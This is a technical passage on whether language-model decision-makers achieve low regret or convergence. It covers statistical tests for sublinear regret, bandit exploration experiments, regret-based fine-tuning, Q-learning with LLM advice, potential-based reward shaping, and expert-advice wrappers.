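Regret theorems rely on assumptions about a model's training, which outsiders cannot inspect for commercial models. Researchers therefore mostly test the theorems' conclusion, by having a language model make repeated decisions and measuring its regret. These experiments can show that a model makes poor decisions, but they cannot show that it is no-regret, because that property is defined over infinitely many rounds.

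### Why no experiment can settle the question

A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round must tend to zero on every possible sequence of losses. Suppose a taxi driver's regret stays below 10√T for 10,000 mornings. The driver may still go to the worse rank every day after that, and the regret will then grow linearly. Conversely, a driver who loses 5 minutes a morning against the best fixed rank for 10,000 mornings can still make the average tend to zero by choosing well from then on. For a given sequence of losses, being no-regret is therefore a liveness property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and a finite run can neither establish nor refute it.

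An explicit bound, such as "the regret never exceeds 10√T", is a safety property, so one sequence of losses that pushes the regret above the bound refutes it. However, the theorems rarely give a bound that can be tested this way, because they leave constants unspecified. Language models add a practical obstacle. Once the history is too long for the prompt, the encoder has to shorten it, and any claim about the long run then depends on the summary as well as the model.

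### Two tests for sublinear regret

Park and colleagues, whose theorems on Gaussian data and regret-loss appear above, proposed two statistical tests for runs of limited length. The trend test computes the average regret Regret(t)/t after each round and counts how often it falls from one round to the next. The null hypothesis is that the average has no tendency to fall. If it falls s times in T − 1 comparisons, the p-value is at most

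2^−(T−1) · Σⱼ C(T−1, j), summed over j from s to T−1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. This is the probability of at least s heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 25 rounds and 18 falls, it is about 0.01.

The regression test fits the line

log Regret(t) = β·log t + α

to the data. If the regret is proportional to t^β, the slope of this line is β, so an estimate below 1 suggests sublinear growth. For a regret of 10√t, β is 0.5. Negative regret has no logarithm, so Park and colleagues enter −10 in its place.

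Both tests can pass an algorithm whose regret is linear. For example, a regret of t + 5√t grows by at least 1 per round forever. Its average, 1 + 5/√t, falls in every round, so after 25 rounds the trend test gives a p-value below one in ten million. Over 500 rounds, the regression test gives an exponent of about 0.8. Neither test can distinguish an average that falls to zero from one that falls to 1. The coin-toss formula also treats the comparisons as independent, although each average shares nearly all its data with the one before.

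### GPT-4 on random and adversarial losses

In 2024 experiments, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4 and several other models the losses of all actions in all past rounds and asked for a probability for each action, without telling the models to minimize regret. Some loss sequences were random and others followed a linear or periodic trend. In most cases the regret appeared sublinear, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) and follow-the-perturbed-leader (FTPL). The results were similar when several models played repeated games against each other, including 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. In their written explanations, the models tended to compare sums or averages of past losses and to randomize, as no-regret algorithms do.

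The longest runs had 500 rounds. For these, Park and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-4o and gave it only each action's total past loss. They estimated the following exponents:

| Losses | GPT-4o | FTRL | FTPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Periodic trend | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

With an exponent of 0.85, ten times as many rounds lower the average regret by only 29 percent, compared with 60 percent for an exponent of 0.6. The first three exponents for GPT-4o are higher than the 0.8 of the linear example above, so they do not rule out linear regret. The uniform and Gaussian losses were also an easy test, because they came from a fixed distribution within each run. Even the rule of taking the action with the lowest total past loss does well on such losses.

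That rule fails when the better action alternates, but GPT-4 did well in that case because it predicted the alternation. Park and colleagues then made the pattern less regular. In round t, one action had a random loss between 9 and 10 and the other had a loss of 25/t (capped at 10), and the two actions swapped roles every round. Over 20 runs, neither test could reject linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

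The tests gave the same result for losses that depend on the model's answer. In these tests, the experimenters wait for the model to state its probabilities, then assign a loss of 10 to the action it rated more probable and 0 to the other. Suppose a taxi driver faces this adversary and always goes to the rank with the lower total wait so far, or to the station if the totals are equal.

| Morning | Driver's choice | Wait at the station | Wait at the harbor | Driver's total | Total at the better rank |
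|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | station | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | harbor | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | station | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | harbor | 0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

The adversary adds 10 minutes to one of the two totals each morning, so after T mornings the better rank has a total of at most 5T. The driver has waited 10T minutes, which makes the regret at least 5T. A driver who randomizes, and goes to the likelier rank with probability qₜ, has an expected wait of 10qₜ. Then

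Regret(T) ≥ Σₜ (10·qₜ − 5).

With qₜ = 0.7 in every round, the regret grows by at least 2 minutes a morning. The regret can be sublinear only if qₜ approaches one half on average. FTRL with a small step size achieves this because the adversary keeps the two totals close, so FTRL gives both actions similar probabilities.

The calculation also proves that any policy mapping each history to a single action has linear regret against this adversary, however developers trained the underlying model. This includes the LLM policy with fixed random seeds that Gross and colleagues define. Fixing the seeds makes a policy easier to verify but rules out a no-regret guarantee against arbitrary losses.

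### Exploration in bandits

In these experiments the models saw the loss of every action. In a bandit, the model sees only the reward of the action it took, so it has to explore. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested whether the names of the actions affect exploration, using bandits with three actions whose average rewards were 75, 50 and 25. In one version the names were random strings. In the helpful version the actions were correctly named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", and in the misleading version "Highest" and "Lowest" were swapped. The table gives the regret for rewards without noise, on a scale where 0 means always taking the best action and 1 means always taking the worst. UCB1, a standard upper-confidence-bound method, does not use the names.

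| | Random strings | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random strings as action names, two of the three models did about as well as UCB1. With misleading names, Qwen and OLMo mostly took the worst action, although trying each action once would have revealed the best one. Gemini was much more robust to these names, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing recommendation task whose misleading names drew on general knowledge. When all rewards were negative, the models explored more and relied less on the names. Each condition had only ten runs, but the largest differences are too big to be due to chance.

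More capable models can make very good decisions from given information. On a synthetic task with three features, *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had a normalized regret of 0.005 with medium reasoning and 0.029 without reasoning, relative to the best decisions under the true posterior. The paper separates regret due to wrong beliefs from regret due to the choices the model makes given those beliefs. Without reasoning, those choices accounted for 0.022 of the 0.029. The figures do not measure how regret grows over rounds, so they do not directly show whether GPT-5.5 is no-regret.

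### Suffix failures

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proposed suffix failures as a more direct measure of whether a policy stops exploring too early. A run has a suffix failure at round t if the policy never takes the best action from round t to the end. If a policy permanently stops taking the best action with probability p, and every other action is worse by at least Δ, the expected regret eventually grows by at least p·Δ per round. With p = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, this linear growth is 0.02 per round, which is hard to notice in 100 rounds. In a finite run, a suffix failure is only a warning sign, since the policy might have returned to the best action later.

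In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B for 500 rounds on a bandit whose best action succeeded 20 percentage points more often than the others. At temperature 1, which samples from the model's own token probabilities, 17 of 20 runs never chose the best action in the second half, which is called a suffix failure. The average regret was 87 out of a possible 100, compared with 26 for Thompson sampling, which had no suffix failures in 1,000 runs. In Lee and colleagues' theorem, sampling from the model's output produces Thompson sampling because the output matches the posterior. Llama's output evidently did not match it. Raising the temperature to 1.5 eliminated the suffix failures and lowered the regret to 35, but produced more invalid answers.

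Prompts can improve exploration, though not reliably. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found robust exploration with only one of 32 prompt designs (described in Gurjar and colleagues). In that design, GPT-4 reasoned step by step about a history that other software had summarized. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 could perform about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling on two-armed bandits if the success rates differed by at least 0.4, but had difficulty when they differed by 0.2. The number of trials needed to tell two rates apart grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between them, so a gap of 0.2 requires about four times as many trials as a gap of 0.4.

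A model can also fail to explore when its reasoning is correct. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma2 27B gave a correct rationale in 87 percent of cases. In 58 percent of those cases, it still took the greedy action, the one that looked best among the actions it had already tried.

Stronger agents also commit early in more realistic work. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang et al., 2026) analyzed 1,338 attempts by frontier agents to train another language model. The agents settled on a default strategy and changed it between consecutive training runs only 2.1 percent of the time. A single instruction partway through improved the result by up to 17.44 points within the same budget, so at least some of the agents had missed a better option. These results do not measure regret, because nobody knows the reward of every strategy the agents could have tried.

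### Training language models for low regret

Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, used regret to select training data. The model attempts each of many decision problems several times, and the attempts with the lowest regret are kept. The model is then fine-tuned on the full text of those attempts, including the reasoning, and the process repeats. The trainer can compute the regret because they generated the rewards. The model does not need to know the regret at deployment.

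On full-information problems with uniform rewards and 25 rounds, the procedure lowered GPT-4o mini's average regret from 22.3 to 17.1 and its exponent from 0.74 to 0.65. The gains on bandits were less certain. After training on 25 rounds, GPT-4o mini's exponent over 100 rounds fell from 0.73 to 0.70. A test for a difference between the two distributions of final regret gave a p-value of 0.089. For Qwen3-8B, the exponent fell from 0.69 to 0.59, with a p-value of 0.28.

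In the GPT-4o mini experiment, UCB's exponent was 0.81, worse than the language model's both before and after training. Yet UCB's regret on a fixed bandit provably grows only logarithmically if its exploration bonus is large enough. An algorithm with a proven regret bound can therefore look worse over 100 rounds than a model without one, which is another reason not to extrapolate from these exponents.

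The paper also contains a theorem, but it covers a much simpler system than GPT-4o mini. It assumes a single layer of linear attention, independent Gaussian rewards and unlimited attempts from which to select the best. Under these conditions, the optimal weights implement FTRL once a projection keeps the decisions within a ball.

### Lower regret with more suffix failures

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on five-armed bandits with 50 rounds and tested them on 300. One version, trained by reinforcement learning, received a reward whenever its choice matched UCB's. Supervised fine-tuning instead used worked examples of UCB's calculations. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model, over 64 test runs, were as follows:

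| Policy | Average reward per round | Suffix failures at round 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.79 | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on UCB | 1.05 | 6.2% |
| Reinforcement learning to match UCB | 1.05 | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 0% |
| Always the best average so far | 1.01 | 25% |

Training raised the average reward to UCB's level, but the trained models abandoned the best action in some runs, which the original model never did. The difference from UCB is small, at six runs against three for the reinforcement-learning version, and could be chance. However, the model's written reasoning suggests a cause. UCB adds to each action's average reward a bonus of

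C·√(log t / N),

where N is the number of times it has tried the action. In 98 percent of its rationales, the reinforcement-learning version instead used

C·√(log(N + 1) / N).

With C = 0.5, UCB's bonus for an action tried once rises from 0.76 in round 10 to 1.19 in round 300 and keeps rising until UCB tries the action again, whereas the model's bonus stays at 0.42. If the best action has an unlucky first result, the model may never return to it. A policy that followed the model's formula exactly would fail this way with a fixed positive probability, so its expected regret would grow linearly, even though its average reward over 300 rounds is excellent. The model did not follow the formula exactly, since it often miscalculated the logarithm.

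Chen and colleagues attribute this greediness partly to the training data. As a UCB run goes on, its exploration bonuses matter less, and UCB usually takes the action with the highest average reward. A model can therefore match most of UCB's choices without learning when to explore.

### Comparisons with LinUCB

*When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with classical algorithms on synthetic movie recommendations. When the reward depended linearly on numbers, LinUCB had the lowest regret, about 37. When it depended on features of the text, a method that used a language model's reward estimates had a regret of 2.6 and LinUCB had 10.2.

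LinUCB's proof assumes linear rewards. In this comparison, LinUCB won where its guarantee applies, and the language model helped where the linearity assumption is doubtful. On other language tasks, Berdica and colleagues found that classical algorithms given the text as embeddings (numerical vectors that represent its meaning) could match or beat the language models at much lower cost.

### The premises one by one

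The theorems require the tasks at deployment to resemble those in training. Lee and colleagues' bound measures the mismatch with a probability ratio, C. The experiments with misleading names show the effect of a mismatch. In ordinary text, an option called "Highest" is rarely the worst. A model that expects the name to be accurate can interpret a reward of 25 from "Highest" as a sign that the other options give even smaller rewards, so it is reasonable for the model to keep choosing "Highest". If one training task in 10,000 has misleading names and every task at deployment does, C is at least 10,000. Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model can calculate C for it.

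Even a known training set can omit the kinds of problems a model later faces. Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a Qwen model on bandits with rewards of 0 and 1, and the model made systematic errors in arithmetic with negative rewards. It often miscalculated the actions' UCB scores and then did not use the results.

**Optimal labels.** The theorem on Gaussian data requires text in which a noisy description of the hidden losses is followed by the best action for those losses. Park and colleagues suggest user surveys, personal blogs and data annotation as possible sources. Some such text surely exists, but much writing about decisions records what people did, whether or not it was best. Fine-tuning can meet this condition more easily. Zhang and colleagues generated their training sequences with the optimal policy, which they could do because they had defined the tasks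 themselves. For a software agent that repairs code or negotiates a contract, there is usually no optimal policy to generate labels with.

**Realizability.** Lin and colleagues built their weights by hand, so their result does not show how closely a trained language model imitates an algorithm. The Qwen models trained to imitate UCB matched its choices more than 80 percent of the time in the first 50 rounds, which still allows a disagreement in almost one round in five. The fine-tuned model's calculation errors then jumped at round 51, the first round beyond its training length. A proof that assumes exact imitation does not cover such a model, and the bounds for approximate imitation grow quickly with the number of rounds.

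**Stationarity.** The theorems on bandits and MDPs assume that the task stays the same while the model learns about it, but many real environments change. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tested agents with and without such changes. At high reasoning effort, the mean number of actions in the later tasks of an episode was higher with changes than without them, rising from 16 to 37 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 10 to 29 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some extra searching is unavoidable after a change, so these counts do not measure regret, but they show that experience from earlier tasks became less useful.

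Regret-based training has helped only a little with changing rewards. In a bandit whose rewards changed gradually, Park and colleagues used it to lower GPT-4o mini's exponent for dynamic regret from 0.96 to 0.91 over 100 rounds with three actions. No algorithm can guarantee an exponent below 5/6, about 0.83, for the amount of change they allowed. The share of runs that missed the best action near the end rose from 18 to 22 percent, although it fell from 32 to 18 percent with five actions. The theorem on Gaussian data allows for limited change, but it assumes that the model receives the losses of all actions, whereas a software agent usually receives only the result of the action it took.

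## Convergence: learning algorithms that take a language model's advice

A language model can advise a learning algorithm that has a formal guarantee, even if the model's own decisions have none. The algorithm uses the model's output as a hint, such as an initial estimate of each action's value, and keeps learning from the rewards it receives. Many proofs about such combinations concern convergence, which is a different property from low regret.

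### What it means to converge

Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected future reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. A learning algorithm converges if its estimates Q(s, a) approach Q\*(s, a) for every state and action, with probability 1. The policy then becomes optimal too. For example, if the best action in a state is worth 2 points more than any other, it has the highest estimate once every error is below 1.

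An algorithm can have low regret without ever settling on one choice. Suppose a taxi driver goes to the worse rank only on mornings 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and loses 5 minutes each time. The regret after T mornings is about 5√T, so the average loss tends to zero, but the driver never stops going to the worse rank. Conversely, a driver who visits the worse rank on one morning in ten to keep the estimates current learns both waiting times perfectly, but loses half a minute per morning on average, forever.

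Training can stabilize, meaning that its scores or estimates stop changing, without reaching the correct result. Experimental papers often use an even weaker criterion for convergence. Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics*, counts an agent as converged once it reaches 80 percent of peak performance.

### Why Q-learning converges

Tabular Q-learning stores one estimate for each pair of state and action. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

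Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max_b Q(s′, b)].

The step size α lies between 0 and 1, and the expression in square brackets is the target. Averaging the target over all possible next states gives the Bellman operator B:

(BQ)(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·[r + γ·max_b Q(s′, b)], summed over s′.

Suppose two tables differ by at most D in every entry. Their maxima over b then also differ by at most D. The operator averages these maxima and multiplies them by γ, so after one application the tables differ by at most γD. This makes B a contraction, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes as

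‖BQ₁ − BQ₂‖ ≤ γ·‖Q₁ − Q₂‖,

where ‖·‖ is the largest absolute entry. Exactly one table stays unchanged under B, namely Q\*, and repeated application leads to it from anywhere. With γ = 0.9, an error of 9 falls below 0.01 after 65 applications. With γ = 0.99, it takes 677.

Q-learning cannot apply B directly because B requires the transition probabilities, which are unknown. Each update uses only one sampled next state, so its target is the correct average plus noise with mean zero. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) sketches how a proof handles this noise for problems in which the agent tries to reach a goal. Suppose the error stays below X from some time on. The contraction pulls the error toward βX, where β < 1 plays the role of γ, and the accumulated noise eventually stays below δX for a small δ. The error therefore drops below (β + 2δ)X. With β = 0.9 and δ = 0.04, this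 bound is 2 percent lower than X, and repeating the argument shows that the error converges to zero.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the theorem for discounted MDPs with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards. The theorem also requires the two conditions that Dietterich recounts, that every action be tried infinitely often in every state and that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. For each state-action pair, the step sizes must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

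Convergence places no condition on the starting values, so a language model's advice can be used to set them. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) starts every estimate at zero, but the ceiling argument works from any finite initial error.

Convergence proofs in this field are easy to get wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists a published paper whose erratum withdraws a major result and a textbook whose second edition fixes a major gap in the first. Zhang therefore proved the convergence of Q-learning in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. His theorem assumes that the agent chooses its actions by a fixed policy, so it covers a learner that starts from a model's advice but not one that uses the advice to choose which actions to try. Regehr and Ayoub's theorem allows any way of choosing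 actions that meets the two conditions.

### A wrong starting value

Suppose a language model estimates that an action is worth 10, but the action always ends the episode with a reward of 1, so the target is always 1. With a step size of 0.5, each update halves the error, so after n updates the estimate is 1 + 9/2ⁿ. The table compares this with two other choices of step size.

| Updates | Step size always 1/2 | Step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Step sizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … |
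|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 4.38 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 3.25 | 3.95 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.82 | 3.60 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 3.60 |

In the last column, the step sizes add up to only 1, so the estimate settles at a wrong value that still reflects the advice. The constant step size removes the advice's influence fastest, but the squares of its steps have an infinite sum. That is harmless here because the reward never varies. If the reward were 0 or 2 with equal probability, the estimate would keep fluctuating around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The step sizes in the middle column satisfy both conditions and average out such noise, but they remove the advice's influence more slowly. The error takes 900 updates to fall below 0.01, compared with 10 for the constant step size.

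The example also assumes that the learner keeps trying the action. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it soon corrects a value of 10 that was too high. But if the model gives this action a value of −10 and the alternative is worth 0.5, the learner never tries the better action and never corrects the estimate. Taking random actions with a small probability prevents this, because the learner then keeps trying every action in every state it keeps returning to. The proof therefore holds however wrong the model's values are, as long as its advice never permanently rules out an action.

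### Advice during training

*From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024) also applies the model's advice later. GPT-4o is given a description of the task and writes code that assigns high values to some state–action pairs and low values to others. At chosen moments, the learner adjusts its estimates toward these values, then returns to learning from experience. If the number of adjustments is finite, the estimates have the same limit as without advice, because after the last adjustment the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning from a new starting point.

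Permanent advice changes the values that the algorithm converges to, because adding a bonus h(s, a) to the target in every update has the same effect as adding it to the reward. For example, if an action worth 1 always gets a bonus of 0.5, its estimate converges to 1.5, and the learner prefers it to an action worth 1.2 with no bonus.

Both papers by Wu prove convergence to a limit that is optimal for a "sampled MDP", whose transition probabilities and rewards come from the agent's recorded experience. This is a weaker result than convergence to Q\*. If the record contains no trip to the filling station, the best policy for the record does not include one, even if every good policy for the real taxi does. The limit equals Q\* only if the agent's experience eventually covers everything that matters, which is again the condition on exploration.

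According to the papers, on the order of |S|²/(2ε²)·ln(2|S|·|A|/δ) samples also bring the estimates within ε of the limit with probability 1 − δ. For the taxi with 500 states and six actions, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.5 million samples if the constant factor is 1. Wu concludes that learning corrects the model's wrong values in a finite number of steps. However, the formula omits the size of the wrong value and the discount factor, which both affect how long an error lasts, as the examples above show.

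### Potential-based reward shaping

Another way to give advice is to change the rewards, but a poorly chosen bonus changes which behavior earns the most reward. Suppose the taxi gets 5 extra points whenever it enters the filling station. It loses 2 points by driving out and back in, so each loop gains 3 points. With no time limit, the taxi scores highest by repeating this loop forever and never delivering a passenger.

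Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run, the discounted extra rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. When they are summed, every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels, provided that Φ is bounded and is zero in states where an episode ends. The extra reward therefore shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. If the station has a potential of 5, all other squares have 0 and γ is 1, the taxi gains 5 points when it enters the station and loses 5 when it leaves, so the loop earns no extra reward.

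A language model can supply Φ by rating how promising each state looks, and the optimal policy is the same whatever the ratings. The method is closely related to giving advice through starting values. Suppose one learner receives the shaped rewards and starts at Q₀(s, a), while another receives the original rewards and starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, the first learner's target is always lower by exactly Φ(s), so the difference between their tables never changes and they always rank the actions in each state identically. However, potential-based shaping can recommend one action over another in the same state only through the states they lead to, which Wu gives as a reason for advising on Q-values directly.

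### Why the proof fails for neural networks

An agent that reads camera images or long documents cannot store a table with one entry per state and action, so it computes its estimates with a neural network. Many of these estimates share the same weights, so correcting one can make others worse, whereas an update to a table changes only one entry.

A well-known example uses a single weight w, with estimated values of w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero and w = 0 represents them exactly. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. In state 1, the estimate is w and the target is 0.9·2w = 1.8w, so the update raises w by 8 percent. In state 2, the estimate is 2w and the target is 1.8w, so the update lowers w by 4 percent. Alternating between the two multiplies w by 1.08·0.96 ≈ 1.037 each round.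 If wrong advice sets w to 10 at the start, w grows to about 370 after 100 rounds, even though the learner visits both states equally often and there is no noise.

The contraction argument fails because the algorithm also fits a network to the targets, which can increase the largest error by more than B reduces it. Wu caps the targets at the highest possible value to prevent divergence. The cap keeps the estimates bounded, but they can still be wrong.

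All of Wu's experiments use neural networks, so the theorems for tabular learning do not apply to them. In the first paper, the advised learner was faster than the same algorithm (TD3) without advice in all eight tasks. It needed 269,000 steps instead of 474,000 to make a simulated robot hop, but the gain was smaller for walking (514,000 instead of 569,000). In a pendulum task, it recovered from deliberately wrong advice, whereas a learner with a permanent reward bonus did not. Across 20 tasks, the second paper reports an average improvement of 16.87 percent over the best competing method in each task. However, its procedure starts 20 agents and discards the worse half early in training, so some of the gain may come from this selection.

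### Guarantees that depend on the model's quality

The proofs about tables would still hold if a random number generator replaced the language model. Stronger guarantees are possible if a proof assumes that the model has some skill. *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that it predicts well. In the paper's method, RAFA, the model reads the history and predicts what each action would lead to. A search over these predictions finds a plan several steps long, but the agent carries out only the first action, adds the result to the history and plans again.

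The central assumption is that, for every history, the model's predictions of the next state and reward equal the true Bayesian posterior. This is the same kind of exact fit that Lee and colleagues assume for decision-pretrained transformers. For a version of RAFA that adds a bonus for exploration, the Bayesian regret is then at most of order

L·√(H·T)/(1 − γ) + ε·T/(1 − γ) + L·H/(1 − γ),

where L bounds the values, H is the expected amount of uncertainty about the environment that the agent resolves, and ε is the error of the planner. The middle term grows linearly. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it adds 0.1 per step, or 1,000 over 10,000 steps. To keep the regret at order √T, the planning error has to shrink as T grows, which requires ever more thorough search.

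The theorem also requires the agent to update the history it plans with only when its uncertainty has fallen by a fixed amount, which nobody can compute for a commercial model. In the experiments, the agent updated after an unexpected reward or a series of failures. With GPT-4, RAFA solved 93 percent of the puzzles in an arithmetic game, compared with 81 percent for a tree search without such learning. As evidence for the assumption that the model's predictions equal the posterior, Liu and colleagues show that predictions improve when the prompt contains more examples, which is a much weaker result.

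Posterior sampling also depends on correct beliefs. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) divide the algorithm among three language models. One maintains a written summary of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, another invents an environment consistent with the summary, and the third acts as if that environment were real. The original algorithm has proven bounds on its Bayesian regret, but Arumugam and Griffiths point out that the written summary is not a true posterior, and they prove no new theorem. In a small navigation task with random transitions, regret was linear with GPT-4o and sublinear with o1-mini. In a larger version of the task, planning errors returned even with o1-mini.

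This method cannot recover if the initial list of hypotheses omits the true one. In a customer service task, GPT-4o wrote the list of possible causes of a complaint and sometimes left out the true cause. An omitted cause has a prior probability of zero, which stays at zero because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence. If the prior had been 0.001, ten observations, each twice as likely under the true cause as under the others, would have raised the true cause's probability to about one half. Q-learning, by contrast, can recover from any finite wrong value.

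### HELiX and the cost of a small error

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that never see a reward and learn only from language feedback. Its algorithm, HELiX, keeps a set of hypotheses about the task and removes those that the feedback contradicts. In the game Battleship, a hypothesis is an arrangement of ships, and "miss at D4" rules out every arrangement with a ship on D4. If some action is optimal under all remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it follows the principle behind UCB and takes the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis.

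Verbal feedback can be much more informative than rewards. Suppose an agent must find a sequence of five steps with ten options for each. If it learns only whether the whole sequence is right, the measure of difficulty in the regret bound is of order 10⁵. The measure falls to order 10·5 = 50 if the agent learns which step is the first wrong one, and to order 5 if it also learns the correction.

The regret of HELiX grows at most like T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors and this measure of difficulty. The proof assumes that the agent can compute the reward of any action under any hypothesis, that it can check hypotheses against feedback, and that the true hypothesis on average passes this check at least as well as any other. Xu and colleagues also consider computed rewards that are wrong by up to δ. The score of the chosen action may then be δ too high and that of the best action δ too low,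 so each step can lose 2δ more, which adds a term of order δT to the regret bound. With δ = 0.05, this term reaches 2·0.05·10,000 = 1,000 after 10,000 steps, which equals 10,000^(3/4), and from then on it grows faster than the original bound. The guarantee degrades gradually, but HELiX is no longer provably no-regret, because the bound on the average loss levels off at about 2δ instead of falling to zero.

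In practice, a language model proposes a few hypotheses, suggests an action for each and scores every combination. Xu and colleagues checked ten games of Battleship by hand and found the true hypothesis among the proposals in about 96 percent of the steps. If misses were independent, a 20-step game would still have a 56 percent chance of at least one miss. The implementation can recover from a miss because it proposes new hypotheses at every step, whereas the algorithm in the theorem never restores a hypothesis it has removed.

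### A bound against a standard baseline

Some guarantees need no assumption about the model and still improve when the model is good. An expert-advice algorithm provides one. Suppose a standard algorithm and a language model each recommend an action in every round, and losses lie between 0 and 1. The wrapper gives each adviser the weight

wᵢ = exp(−η·Lᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the adviser's total loss so far and η is a small positive number. It follows each adviser with a probability proportional to its weight.

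The sum of the two weights starts at 2 and never falls below the weight of the standard algorithm, exp(−η·L_standard). In a round in which the wrapper has the expected loss ℓ, the sum shrinks at least by the factor exp(−η·ℓ + η²/8). Multiplying these factors over T rounds and taking logarithms gives

L_wrapper ≤ L_standard + (ln 2)/η + η·T/8.

The same holds with the language model's loss in place of L_standard. Choosing η = √(8·ln 2/T) makes the two last terms as small as possible:

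L_wrapper ≤ min(L_standard, L_model) + √(T·ln 2/2).

For T = 10,000, the last term is 59. If the standard algorithm has a total loss of 3,000 and the language model 9,000, the wrapper's expected loss is at most 3,059. If the language model's loss is instead 1,000, the bound falls to 1,059.

This version requires the losses of both recommendations. If the wrapper receives only the loss of the action it took, a known variant has a last term of about 167 instead of 59. If the standard algorithm is itself learning, it receives less data than it would on its own, so its loss in the bound may be higher than it would have been without the language model. In an MDP, the choice of adviser also changes the next state, so the wrapper should switch only between episodes and count the loss of each episode as a whole.

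*Efficient Sequential Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2024) applies a related idea to bandits in which each round comes with a description of the situation. An online selection algorithm divides the decisions between a language model and a standard bandit algorithm. The combination greatly outperformed either one alone and called the language model in a small fraction of rounds.

### Whether a guarantee for any advice is about the model

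The theorem about the limit of Q-learning holds for every finite starting table, whether its values come from GPT-4o or are random. The guarantee is therefore not evidence about the language model, and "provably converges" is no reason to choose one model over another.

The guarantee is still useful because it covers the whole system, and someone who runs the taxi wants to know that a bad model cannot ruin the final policy. The model's quality affects only how fast the algorithm learns. In the example with step size 0.5, a first guess of 1.5 comes within 0.01 of the true value after 6 updates, while a first guess of 10 takes 10 updates. Experiments have to measure how good a model's guesses are, and the most informative comparison is with random advice in the same algorithm. Wu's speed tests compare the advised learner only with learners that get no advice.

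The objection is weaker against the expert-advice bound. That bound holds for every model, but its value depends on L_model, which the operator can measure. A good model lowers the bound, while random advice leaves little more than the guarantee relative to the standard algorithm. Even so, good results from such a wrapper don't show that the model is capable. *Efficient Sequential Decision Making with Large Language Models* also reports promising results with a language model of 80 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

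### Reinforcement learning on the model's own weights

These methods all keep the language model's weights fixed, but developers also train language models directly by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that earn high rewards. Convergence is known for a much simpler case. In a finite MDP where the policy has a separate parameter for each state and action, gradient ascent converges to an optimal policy if the algorithm uses the exact gradient of the expected reward, the step size is small enough, and training covers every starting state.

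Even then, training can be extremely slow. With two actions whose rewards differ by 1 point, a step size of 1 and a probability of 0.001 for the better action, raising that probability to one half takes about 500 updates. Starting from one in a million, it takes about 500,000. Training on samples makes this worse. If the best answer has a probability of one in a billion, a million sampled answers have only a 0.1 percent chance of including it. Some common methods learn only from differences in reward between several answers to the same prompt. If all sampled answers earn the same reward, these methods make no change, and training stabilizes even though a better answer exists.

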